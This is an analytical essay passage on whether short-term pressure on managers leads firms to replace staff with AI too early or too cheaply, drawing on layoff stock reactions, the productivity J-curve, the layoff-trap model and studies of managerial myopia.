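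CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Those 13 were down by an average of about 25 percent, a figure that excludes the other ten companies, which were not down. Nike was down about 35 percent and Salesforce about 32 percent. The tally compares raw prices without adjusting for movements in the market or the industry, as an event study would, and many things besides a layoff can move a share price over several months.

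An average near zero can have several causes. Layoffs save money on wages, so if the share price does not move, investors may expect hidden costs to offset the saving. Ma favours this explanation and thinks fear among the remaining staff is one of the largest such costs. On Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, comments about AI became much more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Productivity was also lower where employees felt worse about AI. This does not show that their feelings lowered productivity, because a company in trouble may well have staff who are both unhappy and unproductive.

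Investors may also have expected the news. Suppose a job cut will add 5 percent to a company's value and investors already think it 80 percent likely. The share price will then have risen by about 4 percent before the announcement, and will rise by only about 1 percent on the day.

Or good and bad cuts may cancel out. If 40 percent of announcements raise the share price by 6 percent and the other 60 percent lower it by 4 percent, the average change is zero, although every company's price moved. Reports from the autumn 2026 earnings season support this. Shares in PayPal and Microsoft rose slightly after the companies announced cuts, while shares in Volvo Cars fell sharply, according to 金融界's *AI浪潮推动企业裁员 美股财报季重组公告料同比增20%* (2026). Chris Armstrong, a strategist at the bank Berenberg, said in the article that much depends on whether investors think a company is adjusting from a position of strength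 or because it has to. Volvo was responding to collapsing demand in Asia, so the fall in its shares is not evidence about AI.

The announcements are also hard to interpret. Cisco announced nearly 4,000 job cuts on the day it reported record quarterly revenue, according to 560 The Answer's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI*, so its share price that day reflected both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's role. A sample of "AI layoffs" will therefore include some ordinary cuts and miss some real replacements.

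The hidden-cost explanation suits the sceptics best, because it means that managers cannot fool investors by cutting too deeply. It also suggests that managers who cut jobs to please the market are over-optimistic about its reaction rather than short-termist. But an average share-price reaction of zero does not refute Stein's model, in which managers gain nothing from inflating profits but keep doing it because the share price would fall if they stopped. To measure that pressure, researchers would have to look at companies that kept their staff and missed their earnings targets, which a study of layoff announcements leaves out.

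### When keeping skill is the waste

If AI will soon review claims better than people can, an insurer that keeps its reviewers in practice is paying for skill it will never need. This is the best argument for replacing people early, and it does not depend on investors or customers. *Short Termism* suggests that fast change of this kind could make it reasonable for companies to look less far ahead than they used to.

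AI would not have to improve very fast to make early replacement profitable. In the insurer's case, replacement costs owners who discount at 10 percent about 3.6 million over six years. If a better system ends the losses after year 5, the same owners gain 0.9 million. From then on, an insurer that had waited could replace its reviewers too, so neither firm would have an advantage. If the timing is unknown, but the better system has an 8 percent chance of arriving at the start of each year from year 3, early replacement roughly breaks even on average. With larger losses, the chance must be higher. It must be about 17 percent a year if the losses are 10 million instead of 8 million.

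The same reasoning changes the result of Caosun and Aral's model. Suppose that human skill has a constant chance $h$ per year of becoming worthless because AI has overtaken it. In their simplest case, the threshold that AI's own contribution $\alpha$ has to exceed before adoption pays becomes

$$\frac{\kappa \bar S}{\delta + \kappa + h}$$

so $h$ has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate $\delta$. With $\kappa$ = 0.3 and $\bar S$ = 1, an owner who discounts at 10 percent and sets $h$ at 23 percent has a threshold of about 0.476, the same as the impatient manager who discounts at 33 percent. This owner expects AI to overtake people in a little over four years on average, and will use just as much AI as the manager until then. An outsider who saw only how much AI the firm used could not tell the far-sighted owner from the short-termist manager.

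Whether four years is a realistic forecast depends on how fast AI improves and how soon ordinary firms can use it. Tawil's Carnegie Endowment paper, *The AI Labor Debate*, traces much of the dispute over AI and jobs to disagreement about these two questions. The camp Tawil calls "alarmed" expects AI to keep improving in leaps and companies to adopt it with little difficulty, while the "patient" camp expects fundamental limits. An insurer that agrees with the alarmed camp should set $h$ high.

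A firm should not set the same $h$ for everything its reviewers know. A better model may well judge repair estimates more accurately than any person, but it will lack the firm-specific knowledge that Catrinescu describes unless someone has supplied it. Early replacement is therefore easiest to defend where reviewers mostly apply general skill, or where the firm has recorded what they know before they leave.

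## The view that short horizons hold AI back or steer it to cheap substitution

Recording claims reviewers' knowledge takes months of their time and earns nothing while it lasts. The same goes for most of the work that makes AI useful to a firm, such as cleaning up data, retraining staff and redesigning how a claim moves through the department. A manager who cares only about this year's profit has reason to skip this work. On this view, short horizons should make firms invest too little in AI or choose AI projects that save wages straight away.

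### The productivity J-curve

Economists often class AI with steam power and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Such technologies have usually been slow to produce returns. Electrification took a generation to show results because factory owners first had to rethink their factories' layout. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, US productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year in the first 25 years after the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine.

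Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute the delay in productivity gains from new technology to investments that are not counted as such. A firm that buys computers also has to develop new processes, train its workers and give its managers time to learn. Accountants book the wages and lost working time as costs of the current year, so no new asset appears on the balance sheet.

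Economists measure productivity growth as the part of output growth that they cannot attribute to more capital or more labour:

$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - s_N\,g_N$$

Here $g_A$ is productivity growth, $g_Y$ is output growth, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth of capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are their shares of output. Suppose an insurer takes 10 of its 100 reviewers off claims for a year to redesign the department around AI. Capital and labour stay the same and output falls by 10 percent, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent too. If statisticians counted the new process as output, much or all of the fall would disappear. Once the process is running, output rises without a measured increase in capital or labour, and productivity seems to grow faster than it really does.

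On a graph, this dip and later rise look like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure when hidden investments related to computer hardware and software are included.

Investors can see some of what the accounts leave out. In the 2018 working-paper version, a firm's market value exceeds that of its physical assets partly because investors also pay for skills and processes it has built but not recorded as assets. This supports the sceptics, since investors can reward a listed firm for such work before it raises profits. But they have to know that the firm is building something. From outside, a year in which 10 reviewers redesign the department can look the same as a year in which the department gets worse. In Stein's model, investors treat part of any fall in profit as lasting, which gives managers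 a reason not to start such work.

### The early losses at American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* and found that manufacturers who adopted AI became less productive at first, so the dip is not only a matter of measurement. They surveyed about 28,500 plants in 2021. They also compared about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017, then tracked those firms' growth to 2021. The AI was mostly machine vision, predictive maintenance and similar systems, which predate today's language models.

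In 2021, each standard deviation of extra AI use (the typical gap between a plant and the average) was associated with 1.3 percent lower productivity among otherwise similar plants. When McElheran and colleagues compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the productivity loss was about 2 percent.

In both comparisons, other differences between the firms could have caused the loss. A third estimate compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, which used more AI. If having the expertise affects productivity only through AI use, the difference in productivity between the two groups is due to AI. By this estimate, AI use lowered productivity by about 44 percent and profit by about $11 million, roughly what an average plant earns in a year. These figures apply only to the roughly 3 percent of plants that adopted AI because they happened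 to have the expertise. Many of these plants had little digital data, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard the 44 percent as typical.

The plants also built up more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Those at least 25 years old dropped established management practices, particularly having ordinary workers review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues calculate that the loss of these practices could explain about half of the older plants' fall in productivity. The practices had helped managers use what frontline workers knew, so the plants lost institutional knowledge as well as time.

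Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster over those four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew about 0.8 percent more, revenue about 0.5 percent more and output per worker about 0.3 percent more. Young firms did best. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years had no early loss, while AI brought no extra revenue growth to firms older than about 40. Firms that pursued new products and markets lost less at first, but firms that pursued low costs and low prices did not.

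Counting only survivors probably makes the recovery look better than it was, and the data don't show the year AI began to bring gains. AI in 2026 is also much more capable, so the size of the loss may now be quite different. But the delay persists. In March 2026, the US chief executive of KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, said that most companies could not yet see a return on their AI investment, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026).

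The factory study shows why an impatient manager might avoid AI, but it doesn't show that impatience kept any factory from adopting it. About 43 percent of plant managers named cost as a barrier, the most common answer. A patient manager could also name cost when a project is poor, or might be waiting for AI to get better and cheaper.

### So-so automation

Some AI projects have no dip because the firm just installs a system and removes the people who did the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish two effects of such automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines take over work that people did. The productivity effect raises it because lower costs let firms produce more, and they need people for the remaining tasks.

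Suppose human review costs an insurer 20 dollars per claim, and two AI systems could replace the same reviewers, one for 18 dollars per claim and the other for 2. The cheaper system saves 18 dollars per claim, enough for the insurer to lower its premiums, sell more policies and hire people for other work. The more expensive one saves only 2 dollars, too little to do much of that. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology like the more expensive system "so-so", meaning good enough to displace workers but too weak to raise productivity much, and conclude that it threatens jobs and wages more than brilliant technology does. Their examples include automated customer service. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu adds self-checkout tills and airlines' automated phone menus.

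So-so automation is not necessarily short-termist. If the insurer saves 2 dollars per claim every year and nothing goes wrong later, its owners gain slightly. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest causes unrelated to managers' horizons, such as a US tax code that subsidises equipment while taxing employment, and excessive enthusiasm for automating everything. But they observe that creating new tasks for people pays off more slowly than automation, so less support for long-term research probably favours automation. A manager with a short horizon would have the same bias when choosing between AI projects.

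### Choosing between redesign and a quick cut

Suppose the insurer has two options. In the first, its reviewers help redesign claims handling around AI. This costs a net 6 million a year for two years and then earns 10 million a year in years 3 to 6. In the second, the insurer replaces the reviewers this quarter with an AI system that is only slightly cheaper, which saves 2 million a year. It cannot do both, because the redesign depends on the reviewers it would dismiss. The running totals below are discounted at 10 percent.

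| Years the manager counts | Redesign, total so far | Quick cut, total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.5 | +1.8 |
| 2 | −10.4 | +3.5 |
| 3 | −2.9 | +5.0 |
| 4 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| 5 | +10.1 | +7.6 |
| 6 | +15.8 | +8.7 |

A manager with a one-year horizon chooses the cut over the redesign, which leaves the owners about 7.1 million worse off. The firm spends less on AI than it should and replaces more people. Even a manager with a four-year horizon, who can see that the redesign is profitable, chooses the cut. Owners would prefer the cut only if their discount rate were above roughly 27 percent.

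The result depends on the firm being able to do only one of the two projects. If the redesign were in another department, the owners would want both projects, and patient and impatient managers would dismiss the same reviewers. Short horizons would then reduce investment in AI without increasing replacement. The projects are most likely to compete where they need the same experienced people, or where a manager has to choose between them to hit a profit target. The second case has some precedent in firms that cut machinery, software and skilled staff after buying back shares to reach an earnings target.

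### How soon investors and boards expect AI to pay

Before discounting, the redesign recovers its cost early in year 4. Many investors expect results much sooner. The advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of listed companies and 400 institutional investors for its 2026 outlook. In Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success*, 53 percent of the investors expected new AI initiatives to show a positive return within six months. So did 52 percent of chief executives at companies with revenue between 1 and 10 billion dollars, but only 16 percent at larger ones. Boards may be similarly impatient. In a 2025 survey by the software firm Emergn, described in ITPro's *AI is no longer about experiments it is about results*, many business leaders wanted measurable returns within months.

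Deloitte's *AI ROI*, a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, found that most said it took two to four years to get a satisfactory return on a typical use of AI, whereas they would normally expect a technology investment to pay back in seven to 12 months. Only 6 percent reported payback in under a year.

Chief executives were more patient in KPMG's surveys. In KPMG's *Global CEO Outlook Survey* (2025), 67 percent expected a return on AI in one to three years, and none of the 1,300 expected one within six months, according to DIGIT. A year later, the share expecting one to three years was 71 percent, as EconoTimes' *African CEOs Put AI High on Investment Agendas* (2026) reports. These results may differ from Teneo's because Teneo asked about individual new initiatives, and a single chatbot can pay for itself long before a company's whole AI programme does. If so, a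 six-month deadline for each project would still favour quick cuts.

Investors also seem less patient when asked to give up profit than they are in general. In BCG's survey of more than 500 institutional investors, *Building Investor Confidence in AI Strategy* (2026), 37 percent would prioritize long-term growth if forced to choose, and 13 percent near-term results. But only 41 percent would accept AI spending that lowered a company's profit margin by more than one or two percentage points, even for a year or two. If the insurer has revenue of 200 million, the redesign would lower its margin by three points for two years.

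These surveys rely on self-reports, and the firms behind them mostly sell advice or software. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that short horizons hold AI back altogether. In October 2026, nearly four in five US chief executives said AI would remain a top investment priority for the next three years, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026).

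The evidence that short horizons steer firms to cheap substitution is somewhat better, but mixed. In the March survey that Axios reported, only 9 percent of chief executives planned to cut jobs in 2026 because of AI, while 55 percent expected it to increase their hiring. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* that by October, 53 percent were planning reductions in some areas, though not necessarily because of AI, and 86 percent were redesigning roles and teams. At least 39 percent were therefore doing both, but redesigning roles can mean anything from years of retraining to a new organisation chart.

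### What would tell these views apart

In Caosun and Aral's model, output rises as soon as a firm adopts AI, so a more impatient manager uses more of it. With a J-curve, output falls first, so a more impatient manager uses less. Both can be right about different projects. Neither a firm's total AI budget nor its number of job cuts is therefore enough to decide between them. Researchers would have to look at both and separate the spending that pays off late from the rest. Compared with similar firms whose managers have longer horizons, firms under short-term pressure should then differ as follows:

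| If short horizons ... | Spending on data, training and redesign | Jobs replaced with AI |
|---|---|---|
| speed up all AI use | Higher | More |
| hold AI back | Lower | Fewer |
| steer AI to cheap substitution | Lower | More |

The pressure would have to come from something unrelated to AI, such as the date when a chief executive can first sell a large block of shares. Otherwise, the pattern in the last row could come from firms that cut both staff and investment because they are short of money.

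Outsiders can't easily observe what firms spend on training and redesign, so a better test would be the experiment Caosun and Aral propose, in which a firm varies its managers' bonuses. If the firm also let every manager choose between a redesign and a quick cut, those on short-term bonuses should choose the cut more often, even if they end up spending less on AI.

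## The view that the horizon is not the cause

Even if the insurer pays its manager for ten-year results and the manager weighs all ten years, it could still replace too many people. Part of the harm may fall on others, or the manager may be wrong about what AI can do. On this view, making managers more patient would change little.

### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas attribute over-automation to the effect of each firm's layoffs on other firms' sales, since workers are also customers. Short-termism can't explain this result because their model covers a single period, with no later year for a manager to ignore.

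There are $N$ identical firms selling to the same market, and each chooses what share $\alpha$ of its jobs to give to AI. An automated job saves $s$, the wage $w$ minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so the next job costs $k\alpha$ to integrate. Displaced workers recover a fraction $\eta$ of their income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income in this market. Each automated job therefore costs the firms, taken together, sales of

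$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

The firm that automates bears only $\ell/N$ of this. It automates until integrating one more job costs as much as the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. Firms that could jointly commit to the most profitable rate would count all of $\ell$:

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Firms automate only if $s$ is greater than $\ell/N$. If they do, they automate too much even for their combined profit, unless automating everything would maximize that profit.

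With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of 100,000 dollars, AI costs 30,000 per job and so saves 70,000. Workers recover 30 percent of lost income and spend half of their income in the market, so each automated job removes 35,000 in sales. With seven firms, the one that automates loses 5,000 of that. If $k$ is 100,000, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, although together they would earn most at 35 percent. For a firm with 1,000 jobs, yearly profit changes as follows, in millions of dollars compared with no automation anywhere:

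| This firm automates | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

Automating 65 percent earns the firm 4.5 million more whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. All seven firms therefore end up with 1.6 million when they could have had 6.1 million, and their workers' total income falls by 45.5 percent instead of 24.5 percent.

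The table also shows why some popular remedies fail in the model. A basic income that goes to everyone, employed or not, raises sales by the same amount in all four cases, so the 4.5 million advantage remains. A 20 percent tax on profits reduces the advantage to 3.6 million, but the firm still does best at 65 percent. A tax of 30,000 dollars on each automated job, which equals the sales that the other six firms lose, instead makes each firm stop at 35 percent.

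In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, a campaigner for basic income accepts Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's core idea but disputes their verdict on basic income. That verdict is narrower than their abstract suggests. They write that it does not cover every design, and payments that go only to displaced workers reduce the problem because they raise $\eta$.

If displaced workers soon found better-paid jobs, $\eta$ would be above 1, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But they say that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be easy to detect. In their model, more productive AI makes the over-automation worse, because each firm also tries to take customers from its rivals. Their welfare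 measure leaves out what consumers gain from lower prices.

Unlike short-termism, the theory predicts that over-automation should be worst in industries with many competitors, and that profits there should fall as layoffs spread. A monopolist in the model automates the right amount, whereas a short-termist manager could cut too deeply even with no competitors.

### When firms automate because they expect others to

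Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from the same loss of spending but assume that people bring in more revenue per customer than AI does. Suppose a human team costs a firm 10 million a year more than automating, but brings in extra revenue equal to 10 percent of local spending. If other firms keep their staff and local spending is 120 million, the team brings in an extra 12 million and is worth keeping. If the others automate and local spending falls to 80 million, the team brings in only an extra 8 million, so the firm automates too.

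No firm is then trapped by a dominant strategy, and either outcome can last, but foresight doesn't settle which one occurs. When enough firms still employ people to make a human team the more profitable choice today, a manager who looked only at current profit would keep the team. A far-sighted firm may still automate because it expects others to do so before it can next reorganise. Foresight can also lead firms to rebuild teams early. In Banerjee and Wang's central illustration, this instability arises only when AI can work highly autonomously, because every firm prefers to keep its people for less autonomous uses.

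The policy would also differ. A temporary subsidy might be enough to move firms to the better outcome, whereas in the layoff trap they would over-automate again as soon as a tax ended.

When a firm replaces staff, others bear the loss of tax revenue as well as the lost spending. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the employer stops paying payroll tax on those staff, which funds retirement and health programmes. A tax on AI use could replace some of this revenue and make firms think harder about replacement. But such a tax can be too high. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption while poor, low-skilled households consume less. A tax high enough to stop automation protects exposed workers' income but gives up productivity growth.

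Lost know-how differs from lost spending because the loss stays within the firm. Catrinescu reports a relevant argument by Takuma Kimura, who also wrote *Efficiency or Distribution* (2026) about the layoff trap. Suppose relying on AI makes a firm's staff less employable once they are dismissed. If all firms automate equally, the lost spending and the right tax are the same as when dismissed workers just crowd one another out of new jobs. The erosion of skill therefore adds no second externality, but it does add a loss inside the firm, which a patient manager would count and a short-termist one might not.

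### Why each firm leaves training to others

Some of what a reviewer learns is useful to any insurer. Gary Becker argued in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) that a firm in a competitive labour market cannot earn a return on these skills, because rivals will pay a trained worker everything they are worth. He did not conclude that too few people would be trained, since trainees could pay for the training themselves by accepting low wages while they learned. Catrinescu's estimate fits this account, with workers bearing about 93 percent of the €433,000 it cost to develop one expert, mainly through forgone earnings and unpaid hours.

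AI can break this arrangement by making a trainee's work worth much less. Suppose a junior reviewer does routine work worth 50,000 dollars a year and takes up 10,000 dollars' worth of a senior's time. The insurer can pay 40,000, and the junior accepts because a trained reviewer earns 90,000. If AI can do the same routine work for 15,000, the insurer can afford to pay a junior only 5,000, which is too little to live on. If it still pays 40,000, it loses 35,000 a year, and a rival can hire the reviewer away once the training is over.

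A patient insurer has as much reason as an impatient one to stop training juniors and hire reviewers from other firms instead. If all insurers do this, there will soon be few reviewers left to hire. Higher pay for experts would make training more attractive to juniors, but most could not borrow enough to get through it. US insurers still want experienced adjusters but advertise far fewer junior jobs, which is consistent with this explanation but also with several others.

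Patience matters again when the training also produces knowledge that only one insurer can use. Suppose that after three years of training, a reviewer is worth 20,000 a year more to this insurer than to its rivals and stays for another ten years. If the insurer keeps all of that extra value, its net gain is about 5,000 per trainee at a discount rate of 10 percent. A manager who counts only the first five years sees a loss of about 61,000.

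The model in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* describes a patient firm that has no rivals to worry about. Its senior staff earn it 30 per period with AI, whether or not it has any juniors, and recruiting costs 2. The firm still does best to hire juniors and keep them from delegating their work to AI, because its seniors have a 7 percent chance of leaving each period. A short horizon could do real damage in this model, but the model doesn't let other firms poach the juniors.

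AI vendors also rely on a shared supply of expertise. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum from which the first AI models learned much of what they knew about coding. By July 2026, the number had fallen to about 1,400, according to Catrinescu. The decline began before language models, but it sped up once programmers could ask an AI. Asking an AI was a sensible choice for each programmer, but together they stopped producing the answers that the AI had learned from. One firm could hardly change this by keeping its own experts in practice, however long its horizon.

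### Overrating AI, copying rivals and using AI as a pretext

Ford is the clearest recent case of a firm admitting that it overrated AI. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI and feeding it design requirements would be enough. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years to find faults before parts reached the factory floor. Poon's explanation is plausible, but an executive would rather admit to a technical misjudgment than to chasing quarterly results.

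Mistakes like this can be common even if managers are not over-optimistic in general. Suppose five insurers face the same decision, and the later losses will be 8 million a year. They forecast 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 million, so their average forecast is correct. Replacement looks profitable only if the forecast is below about 6.6 million, so the only insurer that goes ahead is the one that underestimated the losses most. An outsider who studied only firms that replaced people would conclude that managers are naive about AI.

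Many managers have little experience of their own to judge AI by. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of executives in a survey said AI had had no impact on employment, and almost as many saw none on productivity. Firms that cut jobs in anticipation of AI are therefore often relying on a forecast, though the survey also suggests that replacement was still uncommon.

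A manager with little evidence may look at what other firms do. When Jack Dorsey cut nearly half the staff at Block, he predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The economist Claudia Sahm disagreed in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026), arguing that Block is not representative of tens of millions of US businesses and that it had other options. Copying Block can be reasonable if Block's managers know something that others do not. It is also safer for the manager, since boards are more forgiving of a mistake that the whole industry made. But a wave of similar layoffs would not prove that firms were copying one another, because they might all have tested the same AI and found that it worked.

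Some firms automate to cut high wages, a motive that has nothing to do with forecasts. *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026) describes a study, co-authored by Acemoglu, which found that US firms since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned more than they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose an insurer pays a reviewer 90,000 a year, the reviewer could earn only 70,000 elsewhere, and AI can do the work for 80,000. Replacing the reviewer saves the insurer 10,000 a year but costs the reviewer 20,000, so the economy is 10,000 worse off. Patient owners would approve the replacement because they keep the saving every year. The study covers decades of older automation, so it shows that the motive is real but not how much it drives AI layoffs.

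In other cases, AI is only the public explanation for layoffs, a practice critics call "AI washing". *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. A firm that hired too many people may prefer to talk about efficiency. If so, we can't infer from the layoffs how far ahead its managers look when they decide about AI, and the firm may not have handed any judgment to AI. It can still do so later, if the remaining staff have too much work and start approving whatever the AI suggests.

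### What longer horizons would and would not fix

Bonuses tied to results in year 6 would not correct the layoff trap, because they would make a manager count more of the firm's own profits, while other firms bear the lost sales. The number of competing firms an owner holds would matter more than how long the owner holds them. If one owner could set the automation rate for four of the seven firms in the example, those four would automate 50 percent instead of 65, because the owner would bear four-sevenths of the lost sales. For portable skills, an industry-wide training levy would do more than a longer bonus period, since it would charge the firms that hire experts without training any.

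The remedy for honest mistakes is better information, but a manager with a short horizon has little reason to pay for it. Suppose the insurer thinks the later losses are equally likely to be 5 million or 8 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, replacing the reviewers is then worth about +4.3 million or −3.6 million to the owners. The average is +0.3 million, so without further information they would go ahead. If a trial revealed the true figure, they could replace the reviewers only if the losses would be 5 million, which is worth 2.1 million on average. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.8 million for the trial, the difference between the two averages.

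A manager with a two-year horizon values replacement at 17.4 million whichever figure is right, so the trial is worth nothing to them. The manager will skip it and may sincerely believe the vendor's forecast. If the losses turn out to be 8 million, the failure will look like an honest mistake.

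## Do managers give up long-term value to meet short-term targets?

Outsiders can rarely tell from one decision whether a manager was mistaken or short-sighted, so some researchers have asked managers what they would do. Others have looked for times when managers had an unusually strong reason to raise the current quarter's profit, and checked what their firms did next. Most of this work predates today's AI and concerns decisions about research, equipment and staff.

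### What financial executives admit to

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20. When asked what their companies might do if profit looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter, about 80 percent of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 percent would change accounting assumptions, which would not harm the underlying business. Separately, 78 percent said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

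Graham and colleagues stated the 55 percent finding more strongly in the abstract of their 2004 working paper, where they wrote that 55 percent of managers would avoid starting a "very positive NPV project" if it meant missing the quarter's consensus forecast. The published question was only about a delay and a small loss.

A more precise question described a project that returns 16 percent at a company whose investors require 12. Analysts expect a profit of $1.90 per share, and the project would lower this quarter's profit by 10 cents. The executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead:

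| Profit per share without the project | Profit per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so the drop from 80 to 59 percent comes from the target. In the last row, fewer executives accepted the project than Graham and colleagues had expected, given that a company that will miss by 50 cents anyway can't meet its target by rejecting the project. Perhaps executives also want to keep a bad miss from getting worse.

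Turning the project down would cost owners only about 3 cents a share in this example, if the 10 cents were its whole cost and it then paid 16 percent a year forever.

When asked why targets matter, 86 percent of the executives said that meeting them builds credibility with investors, and 77 percent mentioned managers' reputations. Only 40 percent mentioned employees' bonuses. One executive said in an interview, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many thought that giving up a little value was better than missing a target because investors punish a miss so severely. Stein's manager is in the same position, since a manager who stops inflating profits while others continue is worse off.

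Graham and colleagues' survey asked about hypothetical choices, and only about 10 percent of those approached replied. They also ran it soon after the Enron accounting scandal, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the books. But few people would falsely claim to harm their own company, so the answers may understate the behaviour. The survey is good evidence that many executives are willing to sacrifice value, but much weaker evidence of how often they do it or whether the spending they cut was worth keeping.

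### When the chief executive's shares vest

Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that cannot be sold until they vest on a set date. A chief executive who is about to sell has a reason to care about this quarter's share price. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses vesting dates to test whether this concern affects investment. Boards mostly set these dates years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the quality of the company's projects that quarter. Actual share sales would be a worse measure, because a chief executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment.

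Edmans and colleagues found that when a chief executive's vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the executive sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Growth in the company's spending on research and physical capital was lower by 0.2 percent of its assets a year, or 11 percent of the average investment rate. The company was also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives tended to sell shares right after such guidance.

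Checks by Edmans and colleagues make short-termism the likelier explanation for the lower investment, although nobody could observe how good the missing projects would have been. One alternative is that worrying about the share price may stop chief executives from overspending on pet projects, which would be good for owners. The researchers reasoned that an executive who was cutting waste would improve other things too, but they found no change in sales growth or in costs relative to sales. The link between vesting and lower investment was also generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. Another alternative is that boards timed the vesting for periods when good projects would be scarce, but the result held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old.

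Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, examined shareholders' later returns. When more equity vests, share returns are higher in the two quarters around share buybacks and acquisitions, but lower in the two years after the buybacks and the four years after the acquisitions. This comes closer to meeting the definition of short-termism, because owners who kept their shares did badly. However, the findings concern buybacks and acquisitions, and the results might be different for cancelled investment.

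### Near misses and share buybacks

A company can raise its profit per share without earning any more by buying back some of its shares. *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company with 1 billion shares whose manager learns that profit will be $2.99 per share when analysts expect $3.00. The company spends $600 million to buy back 10 million shares at $60 each. It loses about $5 million in interest after tax, but its profit per share rises to $3.01. The $600 million is no longer available for machines or staff.

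Almeida and colleagues worked out what each company would have earned per share without any buyback, then compared companies that would have just missed the forecast with companies that would have just met it. Comparing companies that buy back shares with companies that don't would be misleading, because a company with few good projects has both more spare cash and less reason to invest.

Whether a company ends up a cent above or a cent below the forecast is largely luck, so the two groups should be much alike, except that companies just below it have a strong reason to buy back shares. If those companies later become less productive, that reason is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would fail if the groups differed in some other way right at the forecast, but Almeida and colleagues found that they had similar histories and did not differ in how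 much they had cut research or overheads.

They applied the method to about 3,300 company-years at US manufacturers from 1988 to 2013, using Census data on individual plants. Over the next three years, productivity at the near-missers was about 1.3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. For a company with a 20 percent profit margin, losing 1.3 percent of revenue with the same inputs lowers profit by 6.5 percent.

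The 1.3 percent may be too low. It averages the effect over all near-missers, including those that bought back nothing, so the effect on companies that bought back shares to reach the forecast should be larger. Almeida and colleagues also calculated it by dividing a fall of 0.025 by the average of their productivity measure, but that measure is a logarithm, so a fall of 0.025 normally means productivity fell by about 2.5 percent.

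The near-missers cut spending on new machinery and computers about equally in good and bad plants, but they cut non-production staff only in the more productive ones. These staff were supervisors, buyers, and professional and technical employees, whose jobs depend more on judgment than most production work does. Of the workers in the study, they are the most like the insurer's claims reviewers.

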